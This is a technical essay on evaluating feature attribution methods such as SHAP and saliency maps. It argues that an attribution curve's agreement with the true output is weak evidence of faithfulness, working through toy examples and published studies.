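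The noise explanation assigns *x*₁ a curve unrelated to the output and assigns *x*₂ the remainder. The *x*₂ curve still has a correlation of 0.913 with the output, slightly above that of the best exact curve. By the covariance identity, if one curve contributes nothing to Var(*f*), the other must contribute all of it.

One could object that no real method produces such explanations. SHAP certainly wouldn't hand out fixed percentages of the output, because the Shapley rules give zero credit to an input that the model never uses, while the copying explanation would give it 10%. The objection is fair, and it means that the example cannot say how often real attribution curves are wrong. But real methods do make errors of the relevant kind. DeepSHAP's known weakness is that it can divide a correct total incorrectly, and an incorrect division of a correct total is what all three wrong explanations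 have in common. Agreement with the output is a poor detector for precisely that error. (Removing an input and running the model again would expose all three.)

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey list "functional faithfulness" among the ways of evaluating an attribution method. It tests whether the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline, and they remark that methods with completeness "pass trivially". Their remark is about the sum, but it also applies to curves plotted over the true output, with the exceptions already given, because such curves tend to follow the output largely as a result of that sum.

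### Correcting for the overlap

People who design tests and questionnaires know this problem well. They often correlate the score on one question with the total score to see whether the question measures the same thing as the rest of the test. Including the question in the total pushes the correlation up. Lertap5's *Part-whole inflation*, a help page for test-analysis software, warns that this inflation can be noticeable in tests with about 30 questions or fewer. *Subscale/total correlations* (2021) points out that even if all answers are random, the score on part of a questionnaire must correlate above zero with the total.

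When a total is the sum of *d* unrelated parts with equal variance, each part has a correlation of 1/√*d* with the total. That is 0.18 for 30 questions and 0.5 for four attribution curves, as in the roundworm study. A curve with more variance than the other three will have an even higher correlation.

Correlating each attribution curve with the output minus that curve removes the overlap, but it does not lower the score of an explanation that copies the output. Test designers routinely make the same correction by taking a question out of the total score before correlating the two. In the two-input example, this means correlating the two curves with each other. The exact curves then have a correlation of zero, so all of their agreement with the output came from the overlap. The copying explanation keeps its perfect score, because 0.1*f* and 0.9*f* have the same shape.

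The correction is suited to tests, where all the questions are supposed to measure one thing, so a good question should agree with the others. It fails here because a model's inputs don't have to agree. Two neurons can drive a third at different times and in different directions, and a faithful explanation has to show those differences.

### When an explanation has access to the answer

SHAP never uses the true output, so its curves can agree with that output only through the model. Agreement is even less informative when an explanation method does use the true output. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (*Don't be fooled*, 2023) studied this problem, which they call label leakage, in classification models.

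For such models, SHAP and many other methods calculate attributions for one chosen class. If someone chooses the correct class and keeps only the inputs with the highest scores, the inputs that count against that class disappear because their scores are low. In an example from the paper, a model reads a patient's discharge summary and predicts a 55% chance of readmission to hospital. The summary contains the phrase "pt denies chest pain". Without the word "denies", the patient may appear to have an 80% chance of readmission.

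Jethani and colleagues prove that with some methods and some data, the selected inputs can predict the correct class better on average than all the inputs can, which is a sign that the selection itself carries information about the answer. They also prove that this advantage can't occur when the method has no access to the true class. Using the model's predicted class instead removes the average advantage, but an explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is for individual patients. In their experiments on clinical images, biosignals and text, popular methods leaked the true class.

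A model that predicts a voltage has no class to choose, so this particular leak can't occur in the roundworm study. But the true output could still influence the explanation through the analyst's choice of reference data, a time axis to sum over, and perhaps one of several trained networks. If the analyst tries several combinations and keeps the one whose curves look most like the true output, their agreement is partly an effect of that selection. Zenário chose the reference data for a different reason, to cover all sequences and not just one.

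If curves are complete, their sum must correlate with the true output exactly as well as *g* does, which is 0.992 in the toy model. A higher correlation would suggest a more direct leak. For example, if the curves were made by dividing up the true output itself, their sum would have a correlation of 1, and they would be wrong at exactly the steps where the model is wrong.

### What correct attributions can leave open

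Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that even if the curves are the network's exact SHAP values, a user may learn very little from them about how the model behaves. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. If a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, these two conditions make each input's attribution equal to its term minus that term's average.

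The task in the theorem is to infer something about the model's behaviour from the attribution, for example whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the prediction. For moderately rich classes of models, a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing. Random guessing here means ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin, which is right half of the time whether the model is increasing or decreasing. A rule that uses the attribution can raise its worst-case success rate above half for one kind of model only by lowering it at least as far below half for the other.

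A model with a single input shows how this can happen. Let the reference value be 0 and the actual value 1, and consider two models:

- Model A returns the input unchanged.
- Model B climbs from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 1 as the input goes from 0.5 to 1, and continues downwards at the same rate.

Both models return 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual value, so by completeness the attribution is 1 in both cases. But if the input increases to 1.1, model A's prediction rises to 1.1 and model B's falls to 0.8. Because their attributions are identical, we can't distinguish the models from the attribution, however we interpret it.

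The example needs a model that can bend between the reference and the actual value, and a reference outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. A linear model can't bend, so the theorem does not apply to it. For 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, an exact attribution reveals the direction of an input's effect whenever the input differs from its average. Neural networks easily meet the richness condition, according to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it rules out a general guarantee that increasing an input with a positive SHAP value would raise the prediction, but it does not show that SHAP values are uninformative about every trained network. A GRU with 125 parameters may well be smoother than the models that make the theorem true.

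Sarpong and Commey misstate Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem at one point in their survey, writing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so disagreement among methods is unavoidable. SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and in the one-input example all complete methods with the same baseline agree perfectly but are equally unhelpful about the slope. Later in the survey, Sarpong and Commey describe the conflict as one between linearity, completeness and a criterion resembling faithfulness. This is closer to the theorem if the criterion means reliably revealing how the model responds near a given input.

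The theorem is also easy to confuse with the one in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. There, "complete" describes a ranking, not attributions with the right sum. The proof starts from different models that fit the data about equally well, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues ask what can be learned about one given model.

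The theorem applies to the step in the roundworm argument that infers an input's importance from a correct and large attribution curve. At step 200, the AVBR curve for DB1 is about 0.2. Even if that value is exactly right, it compares the actual current with the currents in the training sequences and doesn't show whether slightly more current would raise or lower the predicted voltage. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know. They find that once the question is concrete, simply running the model many times with altered inputs can work better than many complex attribution methods.

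## Faithful to the data, to the model's behaviour or to its internal steps

An explanation of a network can describe the data, the network's behaviour or its internal steps. "Current into the AVB neurons raises the voltage of DB1" describes the data, which here come from the simulated worm. "Raising the AVB inputs raises the network's prediction for DB1" describes the network's behaviour, meaning the output it returns for each possible input. "One of the four hidden units stores the recent AVB current" describes its internal steps. Any of these statements can be true while the others are false. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the model's reasoning process. This definition rules out statements about the data but leaves open whether an explanation has to get the internal steps right or only the behaviour.

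### When the network misses a peak

Suppose that the true output is the sum of two inputs, but the trained network responds only to *x*₁. It reproduces one peak and misses the other. With an all-zero reference, the SHAP values are:

| Step | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | True output | Predicted output | SHAP value of *x*₁ | SHAP value of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
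| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curve of *x*₁ has a correlation of 0.58 with the true output, and the curve of *x*₂ is flat. Now imagine a mistaken explanation that gives *x*₂ the curve 0, 0, 0, 4. Both curves then have a correlation of 0.58 with the true output, and their sum matches it perfectly. Plotted over the true output, this explanation looks better than the exact one, because a curve now rises under each peak. But the network does not respond to *x*₂ at all, and anyone trying to find out why it misses the second peak needs to see the flat curve. (Plotting the predicted output as well would expose the mistake, since the curves sum to 4 at a step where the network returns 0.)

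Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human-provided gold labels guards against this kind of mistake. They argue that wrong predictions need explaining too, and that such labels bring in people's expectations of what the model *should* do, which shifts the test towards measuring plausibility. The simulated voltages in the roundworm study play the same role as gold labels, because they are what the network should return. A test that scores curves by their resemblance to these voltages gives a higher score to the explanation of a better network than to the explanation of the actual one.

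This problem is hard to see when the network is accurate, because the predicted output almost equals the true output and an explanation that resembles one also resembles the other. Only the network's errors can distinguish an explanation that is right about the network from one that is right about the data. The roundworm networks' errors are tiny, so they provide little evidence, and readers could not find them in the plots, which omit the predicted output.

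### A close match to the network, a poor match to the data

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how far faithfulness to a network and accuracy about the data can diverge. The explanations in this study are surrogates, simple models that imitate a complicated one. Eshbaugh trained a neural network on each dataset and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The surrogate's fidelity is the proportion of the variance in the network's predictions that it reproduces:

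$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

Here *f* is the network and *g* is the linear surrogate. For comparison, Eshbaugh also fitted an ordinary linear model directly to the true values. The results for a dataset of medical insurance costs were:

| Model | *R*² against the network's predictions | *R*² against the true costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
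| Linear model fitted to the network (surrogate) | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear model fitted to the true costs | – | 0.78 |

If we could judge the two linear models only by comparing them with the true costs, we would choose the wrong one as the better description of the network. We would pick the model with an *R*² of 0.78 because it agrees better with the data, but Eshbaugh fitted the other model, the surrogate, to the network.

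The gap is larger than it would be if the network's errors were unrelated to its inputs. In that case, the unexplained variance would add up to about 20%, with 13% from the network's own errors and about 7% from the surrogate's failure to reproduce 8% of the network's variance. The surrogate's *R*² against the true costs would then be about 0.80, still below the network's 0.87. The actual value of 0.67 suggests that this network's errors followed a pattern, or that the surrogate was not quite the best linear fit, so the size of the gap may be specific to this case.

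Eshbaugh's experiment with Californian house prices is more telling, because there the match to the data changed while fidelity did not. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range and tested it there and on the top and bottom tenths. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top range. In the middle range, the surrogate's root-mean-square error against the true prices was 0.199 higher than the network's, but in the top range it was 0.086 lower. The surrogate imitated the network equally well in both ranges, and outperformed it where the network itself had become unreliable. (In the bottom tenth, fidelity fell to 0.29.)

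These experiments compare predictions rather than attribution curves. Eshbaugh uses them to warn that a faithful explanation of a model may be a poor guide to the data. For the roundworm study, it matters more that a good match to the data does little to show which explanation is faithful.

### An input that cancels noise

Correct curves can look quite unlike the output even when the model is perfect. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case in which one input carries a signal plus noise and another carries only the noise. Call the signal *s* and the noise *n*, so that *x*₁ = *s* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*. The target is *s*, and the model *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers it exactly. In the following example the noise is three times as large as the signal, and the four steps serve as the reference data:

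| Step | *s* | *n* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output | SHAP value of *x*₁ | SHAP value of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 | −4 | 3 |

The output alternates between 1 and −1. The curve of *x*₁ falls steadily from 4 to −4, and the curve of *x*₂ steps up once. Their correlations with the output are 0.316 and 0. Both consist mostly of noise, which disappears only when we add the two curves.

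If the noise is *k* times as large as the signal, the better curve has a correlation of 1/√(1 + *k*²) with the output, which is 0.71 for *k* = 1 and 0.10 for *k* = 10. The covariance identity still holds, but the correlation approaches zero as *k* grows because the curves get larger. A wrong explanation that assigns the whole output to *x*₁ and nothing to *x*₂ is also complete, and its curve for *x*₁ has a correlation of 1 with the output.

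Statisticians call an input like *x*₂ a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the target but improves the prediction by removing unwanted variation from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would still use age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual. In recordings from real nervous systems, electrodes often pick up the same interference, and a network could learn to subtract it. The roundworm inputs are currents that researchers fed into a simulation, so they contain no measurement noise, and strong suppression seems less likely.

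### Should a correct explanation mark the noise input?

Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation should give importance to an input only if the input is statistically associated with the target, which they call the statistical association property. *x*₂ has no association with *s*, so they think SHAP's large values for it are a mistake. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already defined importance this way, using only the data.

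Their reasons concern how people use explanations. A scientist who saw a large curve for *x*₂ might conclude that *x*₂ is related to the signal and plan an experiment on it. An auditor might find that a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. A SHAP plot looks the same whether the model exploits that attribute or uses it to remove the attribute's influence from other inputs.

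Haufe and colleagues also reject the usual test for such disputes, which is to remove the input and see whether performance suffers. In the example, setting *x*₂ to zero raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 9, and setting *x*₁ to zero instead raises it to 10. By this test, the two inputs are almost equally important, which Haufe and colleagues take as a sign that the test shares SHAP's flaw.

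They recommend the Pattern method instead, which scores an input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, *x*₁ scores 1 and *x*₂ scores 0. This is close to judging an input by its agreement with the output, except that Pattern compares the input itself, not its attribution curve. If *x*₂ must get zero, as they require, and the attribution curves must still be complete, then *x*₁ has to receive the entire output, and its curve has a correlation of 1 with the output. This explanation is wrong about the model's behaviour, but it is the only one that meets both conditions. So whether low agreement counts against an explanation here depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe.

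There are good replies to this, some from the same group. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want to know which inputs a model uses, for example to drop the others, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. A developer who removed *x*₂ because an explanation gave it a zero would ruin the model. If "faithful" means accurate about the model, this reply seems decisive.

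Requiring each input to be associated with the target on its own also fails when inputs matter only in combination. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) makes this point with a target that is the product of two independent inputs. The example works for inputs of −1 and 1, but not for the paper's values of 0 and 1, because an input of 0 already determines the product. With −1 and 1, knowing that *x*₁ is 1 leaves the product equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the same is true of *x*₂, yet the two inputs together determine the product. Neither is associated with the target on its own, so the statistical association property would require an attribution of zero for both, leaving nothing to account for the prediction.

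Confusion also arises over what counts as changing an input. Haufe and colleagues write that intervening on *x*₂ in such an example would not even affect the model's output. This is true if the noise itself changes in the world. If *n* drops from 3 to 0 at step 1, *x*₁ falls from 4 to 1 and *x*₂ from 3 to 0, so the output stays at 1. But if someone changes only the number that enters the network as *x*₂, the output rises from 1 to 4. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, draw this distinction between the features of an object and the inputs that a user feeds into the algorithm. A claim about the model's behaviour concerns the inputs, so the causal relations between the features in the world do not matter for it.

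Martin and Haufe give an example of what goes wrong when readers confuse the two. A patient eats breakfast before a glucose test. Glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 times the grams of carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. Suppose the test shows 130. After a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrates, we would expect 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so diabetes is likely. After 110 grams, we would expect 129 without diabetes, so the breakfast alone explains the result. For a given glucose result, a good predictor therefore lowers the probability of diabetes as carbohydrates go up, and the Shapley values reflect this. It would be absurd to read them as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

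Their remedy, cc-Shapley, replaces some of the observed values in the Shapley formula with hypothetical interventions, which requires a diagram of what causes what. Carbohydrates then get an attribution of zero, which is right for someone studying diabetes but would hide that a trained predictor uses them. *FADO* (2026) more explicitly separates predictive attribution, which shows which features a model uses, from causal attribution, which shows which features to intervene on. It notes that in science the real object of study is often the process that generated the data. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that common goals of explanation require causal knowledge that current attribution methods cannot provide. If so, a biologist who wants to learn about the worm needs causal knowledge beyond a faithful explanation of a network.

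### An input that the model never uses

Correlated inputs cause a further problem, because two ways of filling in the unknown inputs can then produce different SHAP values. The SHAP values so far are interventional, which means they take unknown inputs from the reference data without regard to the known ones. The name comes from the resemblance to setting the known inputs by hand and leaving the others alone. Conditional SHAP, also known as observational SHAP, uses only values compatible with the known inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, but because that version is difficult to compute, they approximated it with the interventional one, which matches it only for independent inputs.

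Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that returns *x*₁ and never uses *x*₂, on data in which *x*₂ is always an exact copy of *x*₁. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both equal 1, the average predictions are:

| Known inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the row for *x*₂. In conditional SHAP, if *x*₂ is known to be 1, then *x*₁ must also be 1, so the average prediction rises to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives *x*₂ a conditional SHAP value of ½ · (1 − ½) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ¼, and *x*₁ has the same value. The interventional values are ½ for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂.

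If the inputs form the signal 0, 1, 1, 0, the output is also 0, 1, 1, 0. The conditional curve of *x*₂ is −¼, ¼, ¼, −¼, which has a correlation of 1 with the output, even though replacing *x*₂ with random numbers would not change that output. Interventional SHAP correctly gives *x*₂ a flat curve.

The equal split follows from the symmetry rule behind Shapley values. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains that this rule requires equal credit for inputs that are equally informative about the prediction. An exact copy is as informative as the original, so the two get equal credit regardless of which one the model uses.

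Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements on 442 patients. The fitted model used only three of the measurements, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. They point out that in a fairness audit, this could lead someone to conclude wrongly that a model depends on an attribute it never uses.

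Sundararajan and Najmi also describe a more extreme failure, which occurs when an analyst estimates the conditional averages from the dataset using only the cases that exactly match the known inputs. When no value occurs twice, as is common with continuous measurements, the only match is the case itself. Whichever input becomes known first then moves the average all the way to the prediction, so every input gets an equal share. Applied to a signal over time, this real method produces the copying explanation, in which every curve follows the output perfectly whatever the model does. Accepting near matches avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the results then depend on how close a match has to be.

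Conditional SHAP also raises the agreement in the noise-cancelling example. Assume that the signal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with the noise again three times as large. One tenth of the variance of *x*₁ then comes from the signal, so the best estimate of *s* from *x*₁ alone is *x*₁/10, while *x*₂ alone reveals nothing about *s*. Averaging over the two orders gives:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{20}x_1 \qquad\qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{20}x_1$$

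| | Correlation of *x*₁'s curve with the output | Correlation of *x*₂'s curve with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.316 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.965 | 0.949 |

Conditional SHAP has the higher agreement, but its curve for *x*₂ follows the signal almost perfectly even though *x*₂ is pure noise and has no association with the signal. Choosing the version with the higher agreement can therefore mislead an analyst about the data as well as about the model. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for both versions in their own example and found that both give credit to the noise input.

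### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general. Interventional SHAP is true to the model, because it gives credit only to inputs that the model uses. Conditional SHAP is true to the data, because it spreads credit among inputs that carry the same information. (The noise-cancelling example shows that "true to the data" needs some care.)

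One of their models computes *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃. Each input has a mean of zero, and all three equal 1 in the example being explained, so the interventional SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If *x*₂ and *x*₃ are correlated, conditional SHAP moves credit from *x*₃ to *x*₂. For normally distributed inputs with unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, the values for *x*₂ and *x*₃ become 2.4 and 2.6, and both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

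Chen and colleagues then tried both versions on practical tasks. In one, a model predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and this depends on the bank's model. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost inevitable because the model is linear in the log odds of default, so a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly the change that results from setting it to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates what interventional SHAP means but does little to test it.

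The other task was to find genes that influence the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If the model uses the wrong gene, interventional SHAP gives no credit to the one that affects the response, whereas conditional SHAP gives it some. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. But Chen and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by keeping interventional SHAP and fitting a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. This took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation. Someone who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

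Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most uses of explainable AI. The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. In the example with the copy, it combines *x*₁ = 1 with *x*₂ = 0, which never occurs in the data. Training does not constrain what a network does with such inputs, so its response to them may not be part of the behaviour we want to explain.

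Three models that behave identically whenever *x*₂ equals *x*₁ make the disagreement concrete:

| Model | Interventional shares of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Conditional shares of *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | all, none | half, half |
| *x*₂ | none, all | half, half |
| (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 | half, half | half, half |

Conditional SHAP cannot distinguish these models, because they differ only on inputs that never occur. If the two inputs are sensors and one breaks, however, the difference soon matters. Agreement with the output does not help to choose between the rows or the columns, because every curve that is not flat has a correlation of 1 with the output.

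Later work has not settled the matter. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that considers both the prediction and the probability of the input. It guarantees zero credit only for a feature that affects neither, so the unused copy may still receive credit. The attributions also sum to a difference of probability-weighted predictions rather than to the prediction minus the baseline.

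König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, favour conditional averages for learning about the data. They also explain the best possible predictor rather than a particular trained model. They find that even then, a single score per input mixes several effects. In their housing example, distance from the ocean is useful on its own, but longitude and latitude can replace it. Longitude and latitude provide little information separately but a lot together. König and colleagues therefore report what an input contributes on its own separately from what it contributes through interactions and overlap with other inputs.

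In 2026, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* described the conditional version as standard, while Sarpong and Commey listed the interventional version as the default in KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation. They agree with Sundararajan and Najmi that authors should state which version they used. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly that an attribution score has no meaning apart from the question it is supposed to answer. When a language model writes a sentence, for example, the words it has already produced are both outputs of the model and inputs to its next prediction, so whether they should receive credit depends on what one wants to explain.

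DeepSHAP fills in missing inputs from reference samples, so Zenário's curves approximate interventional SHAP and should be interpreted as describing the networks. If the currents into the four neurons varied independently, conditional SHAP would give nearly the same curves. But if the two AVB currents often rose and fell together, conditional SHAP could give one of them a large curve even if the network used only the other.

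### Different internal steps, the same curves

Being true to the model still does not mean being true to how the model works inside. The Shapley formula uses only average predictions, so two networks that return the same output for every input have the same exact SHAP values. Take two networks that compute *x*₁ − *x*₂:

- Network A subtracts *x*₂ from *x*₁ directly.
- Network B has a hidden unit that computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and another that computes 2*x*₂, and subtracts the second result from the first.

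At step 1 of the noise-cancelling example, *x*₁ is 4 and *x*₂ is 3. Network A computes 4 − 3, and network B computes 7 − 6. Both return 1, and both have SHAP values of 4 and −3. The curves do not show that network B adds the inputs before subtracting. If a fault silenced the unit that computes 2*x*₂, network B would return 7, and no one could have predicted this from a SHAP plot. Because the two networks have identical curves and outputs, their curves agree with their outputs equally well. This agreement therefore cannot support any claim about internal steps that is true of only one of the networks.

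Sarpong and Commey list this property, implementation invariance, among the standard requirements for attribution methods. Whether it is desirable depends on what faithfulness means. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the requirement to the assumption, behind many existing tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg report the assumption without endorsing it. It suits someone who cares only about behaviour, but it rules out any difference in reasoning between networks A and B.

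DeepSHAP can produce different curves for two such networks, but the difference is an approximation error, not a description of their internal steps. DeepSHAP approximates SHAP values, which are identical for both networks, so if its curves differ, at least one set must be inaccurate.

To learn about a model's internal steps, researchers have to examine its internal parts, such as single neurons. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term component attribution for scoring these parts instead of the inputs. For the roundworm networks, this would mean scoring the four hidden units. Plotting those scores over the true output could mislead in the same way as plotting the inputs' scores. Conductance, one of the methods that Sarpong and Commey describe, divides the prediction minus the baseline among the neurons of a layer,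 so at least one neuron's curve would tend to follow the output of an accurate network, even if the method had divided the total wrongly.

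## Judging agreement by eye and by correlation

Zenário judged agreement by looking at plots, and other analysts might calculate a correlation coefficient. Both methods can show strong agreement even when the explanation contributed nothing to it, because an attribution curve may repeat the shape of its input and slow signals often match by chance. In 2018, researchers who explain image classifiers noticed that their explanations were repeating the input, and their test for this also applies to signals.

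### The edge detector

A saliency map is an attribution for an image, with each pixel coloured by its importance to the prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using a model or training data. The edge detector's output still looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, and it highlighted parts of the image that seemed relevant to the prediction. Someone who expects an explanation of the prediction "bird" to highlight the bird will be satisfied with the bird's outline. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

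They proposed the parameter randomisation test to catch such cases. It compares a trained network's explanation with the same network's explanation after random numbers have replaced its learned weights. If the two are nearly the same, the explanation depends little, if at all, on what the network learned. In a companion test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

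Plain gradients, which measure how the prediction responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

The result for integrated gradients is the most relevant to SHAP, because both methods are complete. Integrated gradients multiplies each input's difference from a reference value by the average gradient along the path between them. In its explanation of a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird remained recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. However, the rank correlation between the signed attributions before and after fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Viewers mainly notice the bird's outline, which came from the photograph,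 rather than the signs of the attributions, which came from the weights.

Numerical comparisons can mislead too. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and trained networks receive similar explanations by both visual and numerical measures. In a short reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the numerical similarity for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. The workshop paper had dropped the signs of the attributions, and it had included the black background of handwritten digits, nearly 80% of the pixels, which get zero attribution from any network because they equal the reference. The correlation fell to zero when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, and was around 0.4 when they dropped the signs but excluded the background.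 They got about the same value, 0.42, when they multiplied one image by each of two unrelated random vectors and compared the results, so the shared image alone accounts for the remaining correlation.

### Criticism and current use of the randomisation test

A trained and an untrained network can have similar explanations because both explanations are right. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network may respond mostly to the digit. They designed tasks in which training should change which parts of an image a network responds to, such as deciding whether the bottom half of a digit has been deleted. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful explanation must depend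 on the model, but they suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate the existing methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) supports this suspicion, since two existing methods passed the checks after a simple modification that makes the possible labels compete.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that the test also gives an excellent score to a map of random noise, because noise drawn after the weights are randomised doesn't resemble noise drawn before. Binder and colleagues add that randomising only the top layers leaves much of the computation intact. If the lower layers don't use a pixel, the network still doesn't use it, and a faithful explanation should still show this. Guided Backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test, but it clearly beat plain gradients when they blurred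 the highest-scoring regions of images and measured how far the prediction fell. They conclude that the test can show whether an explanation depends on the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One version averages the explanations of about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before making the comparison. Another drops the comparison of maps and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes after full randomisation. No explanation method scored best on every task with the second version.

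Researchers still use the weight-randomisation test, mostly as a minimum requirement. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) applied it to four ways of explaining video classifiers. After they randomised all the weights, the new maps had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.06 with the originals. Two controls that ignore the model, a fixed spot in the centre and a fixed random map, stayed at 1.00. Integrated gradients had the lowest correlation of the four methods, but on the same model and dataset it came last in a test that removed and restored the highest-scoring regions. This fits the advice of Binder and colleagues not to use the randomisation test to rank methods.

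### Attribution curves that repeat their inputs

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) argue that the bird stayed visible because of the multiplication by the input's distance from the reference. This factor has the shape of the input and doesn't involve the weights. In their image experiments, leaving it out nearly halved the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. They list DeepLIFT, on which DeepSHAP is built, among the methods that include this factor, and they recommend comparing explanations with and without it.

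For signals the effect can be even cleaner. In a linear model without memory and with a constant baseline, the attribution curve of input *j* is its weight times its distance from its average. A correlation coefficient ignores the scale and the average level of a curve, so for any true output *y*:

$$\phi_j(t) = w_j\,\big(x_j(t) - \bar{x}_j\big) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \mathrm{corr}(\phi_j, y) = \mathrm{sign}(w_j)\;\mathrm{corr}(x_j, y)$$

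The weight affects the correlation only through its sign. In the toy model 3*a* + *b*, the true output was 2, 7, 8, 3. Here is the curve of *a* beside the raw input and beside the curve of *a* from a model with arbitrary weights:

| Curve | Values | Correlation with the true output |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values of *a* in 3*a* + *b* | −3, 3, 3, −3 | 0.98 |
| Raw input *a* | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 0.98 |
| SHAP values of *a* in 0.2*a* − 1.5*b* | −0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 0.98 |

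The arbitrary model is useless as a predictor. With *b* at 1, 1, 3, 3, its output is −1.5, −1.1, −4.1, −4.5, and its correlation with the true output is −0.06. Yet its curve for *a* follows the true output exactly as well as the good model's curve does. If we already know that *a* and the output rise together, we can infer from the agreement that the weight of *a* is positive, but not how large it is.

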